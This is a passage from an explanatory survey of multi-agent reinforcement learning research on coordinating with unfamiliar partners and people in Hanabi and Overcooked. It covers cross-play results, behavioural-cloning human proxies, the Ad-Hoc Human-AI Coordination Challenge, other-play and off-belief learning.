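The drop in score with an unfamiliar partner is easiest to see in a standard learning algorithm that doesn't use search. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts each player's policy in small steps to raise the shared score. Chirra and colleagues tested four IPPO pairs from separate training runs. The pairs averaged 24.53 points in self-play, but 15.63 when the researchers swapped partners between runs. The standard error rose from 0.02 to 2.13 points, which suggests that some runs happened to match much better than others.

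Larger teams do far worse. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) measured IPPO with two to five players. In the cross-play games, each player came from a different training run.

| Players | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

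In a five-player game, four strangers see each hint and each may read it differently, so it is not surprising that almost nothing works.

Some learners do reach the same conventions in every run. Rainbow, the other algorithm that Bard and colleagues tested, nearly always learned to hint ranks, typically to mark the newest card as playable. They suspect that its short memory helped, because a network that sees only the latest action can learn fewer strategies. With IPPO, however, Forkel and colleagues found that networks without memory were harder to make compatible. They suggest that such networks need very specialised conventions because all the meaning has to fit into the latest observation. The effect of memory probably depends on the algorithm.

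This consistency did not help Rainbow with other kinds of partner. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* reports that agents trained in self-play failed to cooperate well with any of the rule-based programs. According to Chirra and colleagues, IPPO scored 24.43 in cross-play between runs when it was trained with a stronger bonus for keeping its choices random. The runs had converged on one way of playing, but it differed from the way people play, and IPPO trained this way scored only 11.64 with bots trained on human games, compared with 13.60 for ordinary IPPO.

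### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Two agents can get a low cross-play score because their conventions conflict, or because one of them reaches a situation it never met in training, even if their conventions do not conflict. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines whether two policies are compatible by the score alone, so its definition does not distinguish between these causes.

Gessler and colleagues separate these causes with two guessing games. In the cat–dog game, Alice sees a pet and Bob has to say which it is, scoring +10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points. She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, and either player can end the game for 1 point. Self-play pairs use the light and score 10. But "on" comes to mean cat in about half of the runs and dog in the other half, so partners from different runs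 average 0. Every pair would score 7 if Alice always showed Bob the pet, but self-play training favors the light because it scores 3 points more. More practice would not help Bob, because he still could not tell what a new Alice means by the light.

The Button Game removes the clash of conventions. Alice again sees the pet, and she presses one of N buttons. If she presses button a, the bulb that lights up is number

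2a + b,

where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses. Whichever button Alice likes to press, an even number means cat and an odd number means dog, so Bob has a rule that works with every possible partner.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob, in self-play. The agents in each pair succeeded together but failed with other partners. If Alice always presses button 3, Bob learns what to do about bulbs 6 and 7 but not about bulb 10. They then trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, so that he saw all the bulbs. This Bob scored perfectly with every Alice. The other Bobs had failed only because their training covered too few situations, a problem researchers call poor state coverage.

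As a third possible cause, Gessler and colleagues mention that a training run may have produced a weak player. That would lower the score with any partner, familiar or not.

### The state-coverage experiment in Overcooked

Standard Overcooked could suffer from either problem. Two cooks may have learned to circle a counter in opposite directions, which is a clash of conventions. Or they may have learned the same plan with slightly different timing, so that one puts down an onion where the other has never seen one. To find out how much the lack of experience matters, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents on each of the five layouts in ordinary self-play and another ten with a change to the starting positions:

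1. Pair the ten policies with each other in all combinations and record their games.
2. Save every tenth state from those games in a shared pool.
3. Train each policy in self-play, starting every episode from a random state in the pool.
4. Repeat the whole cycle ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

The agents started practice from kitchen states that mixed pairs had produced, but they never trained with each other. The researchers then tested every pairing within each group over 500 episodes.

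| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents worked well with partners they had not trained with, probably because these layouts allow few good strategies. In the other three layouts, some pairs of ordinary agents failed almost completely, but these near-total failures disappeared after training on the added states.

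Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from poor state coverage and that the game is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Their theoretical reason is that both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each can work out a good joint plan from the current state alone. If their plans conflict for a moment, both see the result and can plan again. In Hanabi, by contrast, a player who misreads a hint may not discover the mistake until after playing or discarding the card.

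### How far the conclusion holds

The experiment fully supports this conclusion in only one of the three difficult layouts, Forced Coordination, where the added states removed 53 of the 61 points that separated self-play from cross-play. They removed 60 of 104 points in Counter Circuit and 47 of 118 in Coordination Ring, leaving gaps of 44 and 71 points, or about 2 and 3.5 soups per game. Some of what remains may be a difference in skill, since only about half of the agents in Coordination Ring found a faster strategy, worth around 300 points. It could also be a real clash of conventions, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

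The test was also somewhat easy, because the pool of states came from games between the same ten agents that later played each other. Each had therefore practised in the kinds of situations its test partners create, but a partner from outside the group could still create new ones. The training may also have weakened the agents' conventions as well as widening their experience, because an agent that starts in the middle of another pair's game has to carry on from whatever arrangement it finds.

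Forkel and colleagues closed the gap differently, by keeping ordinary self-play and raising the bonus for random choices, sometimes to 0.50. Earlier Overcooked researchers had used at most 0.1. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. With a high enough bonus, self-play and cross-play scores became almost equal. This does not show which cause was responsible, since random behaviour takes agents into more situations and also discourages them from fixing on arbitrary conventions. But if changing one training setting can close the gap, the standard layouts are not a demanding test of zero-shot coordination in the strict sense.

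Agents can fail with people even in a layout where cross-play between programs reveals almost no problem. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, though they could still have made soup. This is an informal observation about older agents. Agents from ten runs of one algorithm rarely leave plates all over the kitchen as people do, so cross-play between them rarely tests this situation.

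Gessler and colleagues accept this distinction. They note that Overcooked has been a challenging benchmark for ad hoc teamwork because unfamiliar partners of other kinds vary more in skill and strategy than agents trained by the same method. A good score with people in the standard game is still valuable, but it may mostly show that an agent can handle odd situations and be weak evidence that it can work out what a partner means.

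### OvercookedV2

To test that ability, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, in which one cook knows something that the other needs. They made three main changes:

- **Limited view.** Each player sees only the cells near them, up to two cells away in the researchers' tests.
- **Hidden recipes.** The kitchen has several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe of three items. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe, but only to a player who is close enough to see it.
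- **Chance.** The recipe changes at random, and players can start in random places facing random directions.

Without chance, the pair could learn a fixed sequence of moves and ignore everything they see, including any signals. In the main tests, a correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. The researchers added the penalty so that a cook who ignored the partner and alternated between the two possible soups would average zero instead of gaining points.

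The new layouts are of three kinds, each with a simple and a larger version. In Grounded Coordination, which extends the cat–dog game, one player sees the recipe and the other cooks. The informed player can signal by moving in a certain way or placing an ingredient on a counter, or can take a penalty to press a button that displays the recipe to the cook. The button means the same thing to every partner, but self-play agents learn not to press it because of the penalty.

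Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but the players learn whether each delivery was correct. Suppose the informed player puts an onion on the counter and the cook, who doesn't know what it means, delivers an onion soup. If the delivery is correct, both can treat the onion as the signal for onion soup from then on. If it's wrong, the cook can try the other recipe the next time the onion appears. No fixed reading of the signal works with every partner, so the players have to agree on one during the game.

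Demo Cook has no button and gives no feedback on deliveries. The informed player can put the first ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to take the hint and continue.

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods with ten runs each. The first two were self-play and self-play with added states. The third was other-play, which in this study shuffled the ingredients' labels during training. The fourth was fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play partners at different stages of skill. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score. Chirra and colleagues reprint the full set of scores.

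| Layout | Self-play training | Added states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination, Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
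| Demo Cook, Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In four of the six layouts, self-play agents paired with strangers scored below zero, so they would have done better ignoring their partners. Recordings of the games show that when an agent used a signal it had learned, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, an unfamiliar partner either stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup.

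Added states had helped a lot in the standard game, but they made a large difference only in the simple version of Demo Cook, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112. Elsewhere the changes were small compared with the spread between pairs, which had a standard deviation of 50 points or more. Experience of more states does not teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner's actions mean, such as what the partner intends to do with an onion.

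Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive cross-play average in every layout, but its agents were weak even in self-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They trained each agent with only eight self-play partners, each saved at three stages, and such an agent is also unfamiliar with copies of itself as partners. They expected the layouts that require agreement during play to need new algorithms, but Chirra and colleagues later obtained much higher cross-play scores on all six layouts with strategies that language models wrote as code.

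## Learning from records of human play

An agent that trains only with other programs cannot learn the habits people bring to a game. To expose an agent to these habits, Carroll and colleagues used recordings of people playing Overcooked together to build a model that imitates human players, then trained the agent to play well with that model. This became the standard way of using human data in both Overcooked and Hanabi.

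### A clone and a partner for it

The copying step is behavioural cloning. Each moment in a recorded game becomes a training example, with the situation as the question and the person's next action as the answer. Training adjusts a policy π to lower

L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | τₜ),

where the sum runs over the recorded actions aₜ, and τₜ is what the player had seen by then. The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what people actually did. Points don't enter into it. A clone of Overcooked players carries onions to the pot because people do, without any information that soup earns a reward.

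The clone then takes one seat and stays fixed while a new agent learns by trial and error in the other. If π_BC is the clone, the new agent approximates the best response

BR(π_BC) = argmax_π J(π, π_BC),

the policy with the highest expected score alongside that partner. Unlike a self-play partner, a fixed clone can't drift towards a new convention, so the agent has to fit in with the clone's habits.

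Carroll and colleagues had very little data. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played in pairs on the five standard layouts. After dropping unfinished games and games that scored less than about what one person could manage alone, the researchers had 12 to 17 games per layout. They trained one clone on a random half of the games to serve as the training partner, and a second on the other half to serve as a human proxy in tests. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other forever, so the researchers made them move at random after three timesteps in the same place.

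Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook, because the clone was already earning points for both. The researchers therefore started the best-response agent in self-play and gradually replaced its copy with the clone. They skipped this only in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

### Scores with the proxy and with people

The researchers compared the best response with the clone itself, a self-play agent, and an agent from population-based training. In population-based training, three agents trained with each other, and altered copies of the best one periodically replaced the worst. The researchers also trained a best response to the test proxy as an upper reference.

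When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and they struggled even to match the clone. The best response to the clone did much better and came closer to the upper reference. A similar experiment with planning programs on two layouts was less encouraging. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would move did well, but one that planned around the other clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from these players to make planning feasible, so no random move could break the loop.

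They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one of three agents. The best response outscored both the self-play and the population agent in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over both was significant (p = 0.01 and p < 0.01), and in some layouts it also beat pairs of people. These results exclude 41 games in which the person did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

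The advantage was also smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people made up for the self-play agents' rigidity. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the serving area, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to keep out of its way, but the proxy could not. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best response had learned to use both pots, while self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it as the person filled the bottom one.

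These examples look like adaptation to human habits, but more varied practice could also explain them. A clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner practises in a wider range of situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their planners could handle any situation and still did badly with the proxy. The later experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes it more plausible, because practice from varied starting states removed much of the cross-play gap. Varied practice probably accounts for some of the gain in Overcooked, but it can't account for much in Hanabi, where an agent has to know what its partner's hints mean.

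### Why a clone breaks down

A clone learns what people do in the positions people reach. Sooner or later it makes a slightly odd move that leads to a position rare in the records or missing from them. Its next move is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the game further from the positions it was trained on.

Even a low error rate is enough to cause this. Suppose, for illustration, that a clone has a 1% chance on each move of entering a situation unlike its training data, and that it never recovers. A two-player Hanabi game lasts about 66 turns, so two such clones would finish a game without this happening with probability 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52%. In a 400-step Overcooked game, a single clone would do so less than 2% of the time. Earlier errors also do more damage because they affect more of the game. If the error rate is ε per step over T steps, and every step after the first error is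 wasted, the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 steps when εT is small, so doubling the length of the game roughly quadruples the loss.

The problem is worse in Hanabi because three misplayed cards end the game. Dizdarević and colleagues trained two clones on more than 45,000 three-player games. The people they imitated averaged about 23 points, but when each clone played with copies of itself, one scored zero in 76% of games and the other in 66%.

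### When the agent exploits the clone

A best response to a cloned player inherits these weaknesses. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that the records don't show how people would react to moves that never appear in them. The clone still replies to such moves, and reinforcement learning will find any strange move that happens to trigger a good reply. A person who sees the same move may be confused, or may decide that the partner is not making sense and quit.

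Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena, without filtering for skill. The human players averaged 15.88 points. The clone averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always made the move it rated most likely, which removes occasional human blunders. A best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it. Because the clone was only a modest player, the researchers took this score as a sign of overfitting.

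Their alternative, piKL3, keeps the agent close to human play at every stage. It starts with a search that chooses moves according to

P(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the score that the search expects after move a. Suppose the clone gives one hint a 60% probability and another 30%, and the search expects the second to earn half a point more. With λ = 2 their weights are 0.60 and 0.39, so the search keeps the more common hint. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.60 and 0.82, and it switches. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games with λ varying around values from 1 to 10 and trained a new human model on them, which covered a range of skill levels. They then trained a best response to that model, with a bonus for moves the original clone considered likely, and added another search during play to catch serious mistakes.

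The researchers recruited 56 people from gaming forums, social media and online advertisements. Each played one game with the plain best response, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random and nobody knew who their partner was. Lost games counted as zero.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
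| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The averages for the whole group have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, and most of those for the subgroups are larger, so the table doesn't show which program is better. The plain best response scored 23.19 with a clone but only 16.73 with people. Experts were excellent partners for each other but poor ones for beginners, presumably because they relied on conventions that beginners had never learned.

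In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058).

### Building the proxies for the Hanabi challenge

Experiments like these are expensive and hard to repeat, and Hanabi researchers had mostly tested their agents on private clones of human players. Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to provide a common test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, all between people who follow the H-group conventions, and used them to train two human proxies for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

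Each proxy began as a clone. Because clones lose so many games through their own mistakes, the researchers then improved them by self-play with IPPO, the algorithm described earlier, and penalised any departure from the clone. The combined loss is

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_θ).

L_IPPO is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the policy π_θ earns more points. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

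D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_θ) = Σₐ π_BC(a | τ) · log [π_BC(a | τ) / π_θ(a | τ)].

Suppose the clone, in some position, would play a card with probability 0.8 and discard it with probability 0.2. If the new policy uses the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it plays the card 50% of the time, the penalty is 0.19, and if it plays the card only 10% of the time, the penalty rises to 1.36. The policy can therefore depart from human habits where this earns enough points, but otherwise the penalty favors keeping them. The final proxies used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

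To test the penalty's effect, the researchers trained a new two-player clone and refined it with different values of λ. They had each version play 5,000 games with a copy of itself and tested how well it predicted the moves in human games held out from training.

| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
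| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The clone predicted 67.4%. Without the penalty, the agent never lost a game with a copy of itself but coordinated badly with the clone it had started from. Reinforcement learning had replaced the human conventions with others. A very strong penalty preserved the human conventions but also some of the clone's blunders.

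### Whether the proxies play like people

The refined proxies are much stronger than the clones. The two-player versions average 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, about three and four points more than the clones they came from, and they almost never score zero. Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that they still played like people.

One check paired proxies with clones, on the reasoning that a clone would play badly with a proxy that used unfamiliar conventions. In the three-player game, one clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. An agent refined without the penalty rose only from 3.99 to 6.93 with the same partners.

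Another check was how well the proxies predicted human moves. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves in unseen human games, three to eight percentage points fewer than the original clones. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible moves, and the person's choice was among the proxy's top two 82% of the time and its top four 95% of the time. Perfect prediction isn't a realistic target because several moves are often reasonable.

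The researchers also compared people with the proxies on how much players had been told about the cards they played, and on how often they gave a hint when a token was available. People hinted on 47% of such turns, and the two-player proxies on 45% and 48%. The figures for what players had been told were just as close. This is weaker evidence, since two groups could hint equally often but mean different things by their hints.

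Finally, they went through a game between two-player proxies move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-group conventions. They describe the mistakes as very human, because most came from applying the wrong convention. One mistake is harder to see as human. A proxy passed over a blue 3 that its partner had marked as playable for three turns in a row, and played it only after another hint.

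All of these checks compare the proxies with the records or with clones of the records. They are good evidence that the proxies kept this community's conventions, but they don't test how a proxy responds to a partner who plays differently.

### The hosted test and its scores

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that researchers can't download them and train an agent directly against them. If researchers could, a high score would show only that the agent had learned the proxies' habits. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each setting it enters. During play, its agent receives only what a Hanabi player would see. The results go on a public leaderboard. In an optional second test, the agent predicts moves from unseen human games.

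The full dataset is private too. The public part has 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The researchers suggest using 1,000 games in each setting for training and the rest for validation. They deliberately kept the public part small to encourage methods that need little human data, since few real tasks come with 100,000 recorded examples.

The table gives the scores of methods that learn from human games, with the median in brackets.

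| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | Public | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Clone refined with the penalty | Public | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Best response to a clone | Public | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Best response to a clone | Full | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| The proxies with each other | Full | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

The method that produced the proxies scores 12.76 points in the two-player game when it uses only the public games, so the amount of data makes a very large difference. The two-player best response does surprisingly well by comparison, given that it trained with a clone that loses most of its games. The clone's hints apparently carried enough of the human conventions to learn from. With three players the order reverses, perhaps because the agent must learn alongside two unreliable clones instead of one.

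The best response also imitates people poorly, correctly predicting only 25% of human moves in the two-player game, compared with 46% for the clone trained on the same data. So an agent can be a good partner for a human-like player without playing like a human, although some of the best response's unusual moves may be the kind of exploitation that Hu and colleagues warned about.

None of the methods restricted to the public games matched off-belief learning, which uses no human games and averaged 21.04 points with two players. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack a good way to learn from a small amount of human data.

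### What a proxy can stand for

The proxies represent players who have studied the H-group conventions, and the challenge's records come from their more successful games. In the public two-player set, no game scores below 13 and the average is above 23. Fukushima and Puphal compare this with an average of 18.52 in a broader sample from the same website, and describe even that sample as "taught play, not typical human play". The full dataset also contains no scores of zero, so it apparently leaves out games that ended with a third mistake, and a proxy trained on it has few examples of failed teamwork to learn from.

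An agent that does well with these proxies could therefore be a bad partner for a casual player. The human experts in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 23.14 points with other experts and 9.12 with beginners, and an agent fitted to expert conventions might show a similar drop. Results with one bot also may not carry over to another. Chirra and colleagues tested four kinds of reinforcement-learning agent with one of the challenge's bots and with Will-Hanabi, which averages 21.05 with itself. The agents averaged between 11.64 and 19.70 with the challenge's bot and between 3.96 and 5.56 with Will-Hanabi.

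A proxy also adapts to its partner only within a single game. Its network takes that game's whole history of moves as input, so an unexpected hint can change how it plays from then on, but nothing carries over to the next game. A person who loses a game to a misread hint will probably read that hint differently next time. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, experts averaged 16.93 in a single game with the plain best response and 21.21 when they played with it repeatedly. The two groups were recruited differently, and only the second knew which program they were playing with, so practice may explain only part of the difference.

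A proxy with all these faults could still be useful if it ranked agents in the same order as people do. The evidence from Overcooked is mixed. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues tested an agent trained to handle partners with unusual preferences, first with the clones from Carroll and colleagues and then with 60 volunteers. With the clones, it beat rival agents in Asymmetric Advantages but only matched the best of them in Counter Circuit. With people, these results were reversed. Yu and colleagues say the clones are too limited to reproduce the variety of human behaviour. But in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one agent came first with both a cloned proxy and 73 human participants, though the people played only two of the five layouts.

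The Hanabi challenge still lacks the corresponding comparison. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires games with real people, and they propose comparing participants' scores and experiences when playing with a proxy and with another person. Ranking several agents with both proxy and human partners would also show whether the leaderboard's order holds for human players.

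## Training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions

Off-belief learning, which did very well in the Hanabi challenge without using any human games, is one of several training methods that change self-play so that separate runs can differ in fewer arbitrary choices. These methods are based on the premise that agents are more likely to play well with people if they can play well with agents from other runs.

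### Other-play

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest score J(π¹, π²). Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues introduced along with zero-shot coordination, makes the partner less predictable by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue on the cards, on the stacks and in the hints gives the same game, and there are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. If Φ is the set of symmetries and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling φ, other-play maximises

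J_OP(π) = E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Suppose a pair uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard it". If φ swaps red and blue for one partner, that partner reverses the two meanings and the pair fails. A rule such as "a hinted card is playable" works under every swap, so other-play favours it. In training, the researchers give each player a separate random rearrangement of the colours in every game. One player may see a card as red while the other sees it as green, and the software translates their hints.

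The lever game described earlier, in which nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, shows how this changes the best choice. The nine are interchangeable, but no relabelling can turn the tenth into another lever. Suppose each player puts a total probability p on the nine. However a player divides p among them, random relabelling makes the partner equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the two match there with probability p²/9. The expected score is

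J_OP = p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)².

This is 0.11 when p = 1, 0.25 when p = ½, and 0.9 when p = 0. An agent trained with other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to a strong self-play algorithm, the Simplified Action Decoder, and trained 12 agents with several network designs. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict whether each card was playable or could be discarded, the average was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout.

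Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Swapping colours changes neither this rule nor a rival rule in which every colour hint means "play the first card", so agents with different rules would still misread each other's hints. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play does not consistently choose between incompatible policies that are equally good by its own measure. They added a tie-breaking step and proved that the result is optimal when players share an algorithm but no labels. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that this formal version of the problem did not capture the original aim.

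### A small trial with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without any information about either. Under partial scoring, people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004).

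The difference is large for such a small trial, but other-play may not account for all of it. The winning agent had also trained on the extra prediction task, and the researchers had downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project. The self-play agent's result also shows that playing well with agents that differ only in their random seed does not guarantee a good game with a person, since it averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with such agents.

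### Off-belief learning

In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, and the partner's habits keep changing in response to how the receiver reads hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this circle by fixing the reading before training starts. Their method takes a reference policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁ under two assumptions:

- All past actions, by every player, came from π₀.
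- All future actions will come from π₁.

The assumption about the past settles what a player believes about the hidden cards. Let τⁱ be what player i has seen and done, and let τ be a full history of the game, hidden cards included. Off-belief learning values the player's position as

V(τⁱ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from P(τ | τⁱ, π₀).

The probabilities come from the old policy, and the value of continuing to play comes from the new one. The agent then chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the action's value, calculated in the same way, and T is a small constant.

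At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random. A random player is no more likely to hint red when a card is playable than when it is useless, so by Bayes' rule the hint conveys only that the cards are red. The level-1 agent therefore interprets hints literally. Giving good hints still raises its expected score, which is calculated with a partner that makes sensible use of the literal information.

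Hu and colleagues proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. On the last turn, the best action depends only on the player's beliefs, which π₀ determines. With the last turn solved, the turn before it also has only one solution, and so on back to the start. The proof requires players to take turns. If two players each press one of two buttons simultaneously and score for matching, either button is a consistent answer. The researchers suggest splitting a simultaneous move into two turns and hiding the first choice from the second player, though the order can affect the result. Overcooked would need this change because its players move simultaneously.

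Hanabi has too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so the researchers used games played by π₀ to train a network that predicts a player's hand from the game's history. On each turn during training, the software draws a hand from this network, tries the agent's move in the imagined position, adds the partner's reply and learns from the result. The real game continues separately. The method requires a simulator that can start from any position, which not every task has.

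### The cat–dog game with its original payoffs

The cat–dog game comes from the off-belief learning paper, but two payoffs differ from the version described earlier. In the paper, Alice loses 5 points instead of 3 for showing Bob the pet, and Bob gets 0.5 instead of 1 if he ends the game without guessing.

The table works out Alice's options at level 1, where Bob interprets her action as a random player's.

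| Alice's action | Bob's belief | Bob's best reply | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the light | Cat and dog equally likely | End the game for 0.5, since a guess averages 0 | 0.5 |
| End the game | – | – | 1 |
| Show the pet | Certain | Guess correctly for 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Alice shows her partner the pet. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs and found that they scored 5 with any partner, whereas pairs trained by self-play developed conflicting codes for using the light.

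An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, also starts from random play but trains each level as the best response to the one below. Its level-1 Alice expects Bob to act randomly even after he has seen the pet. If he picks each of his three options equally often, showing him the pet earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8 points, so she ends the game for 1 point. At higher levels, these agents immediately adopted arbitrary light codes. Off-belief learning finds the better solution, showing the pet, because it assumes that only past actions were random.

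### What the higher levels add

Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its reference, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts. If the partner doesn't take an action that looks beneficial, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to. These levels resemble the ladder of hinters and receivers described earlier, except that at every level the agent expects its partner to play competently for the rest of the game.

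The scores below come from Hu and colleagues. The failure rates come from Fukushima and colleagues, who used the released agents to replay 1,000 self-play games for each level, including a fifth level missing from the original paper. As before, the convention gap is the failure rate that card counting predicts minus the actual rate.

| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Score with a human clone | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
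| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Two Level 1 players can average almost 21 points without any conventions. For more than 60% of the cards they play, both colour and rank are known. For another 28%, only the rank is known, but the researchers inspected these plays and found that the card was safe whatever its colour. Level 1's gap is slightly above zero, which is compatible with a player that reads hints literally, because the partner still chooses useful hints and so the few risky plays can succeed more often than counting predicts.

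Agents change most at level 2, where they take twice the literal risk but fail half as often. At levels 3 and 4 they take still more risk but gain only about 0.7 points in total across the two levels. By then they rely heavily on the assumption that their partner hints with a purpose.

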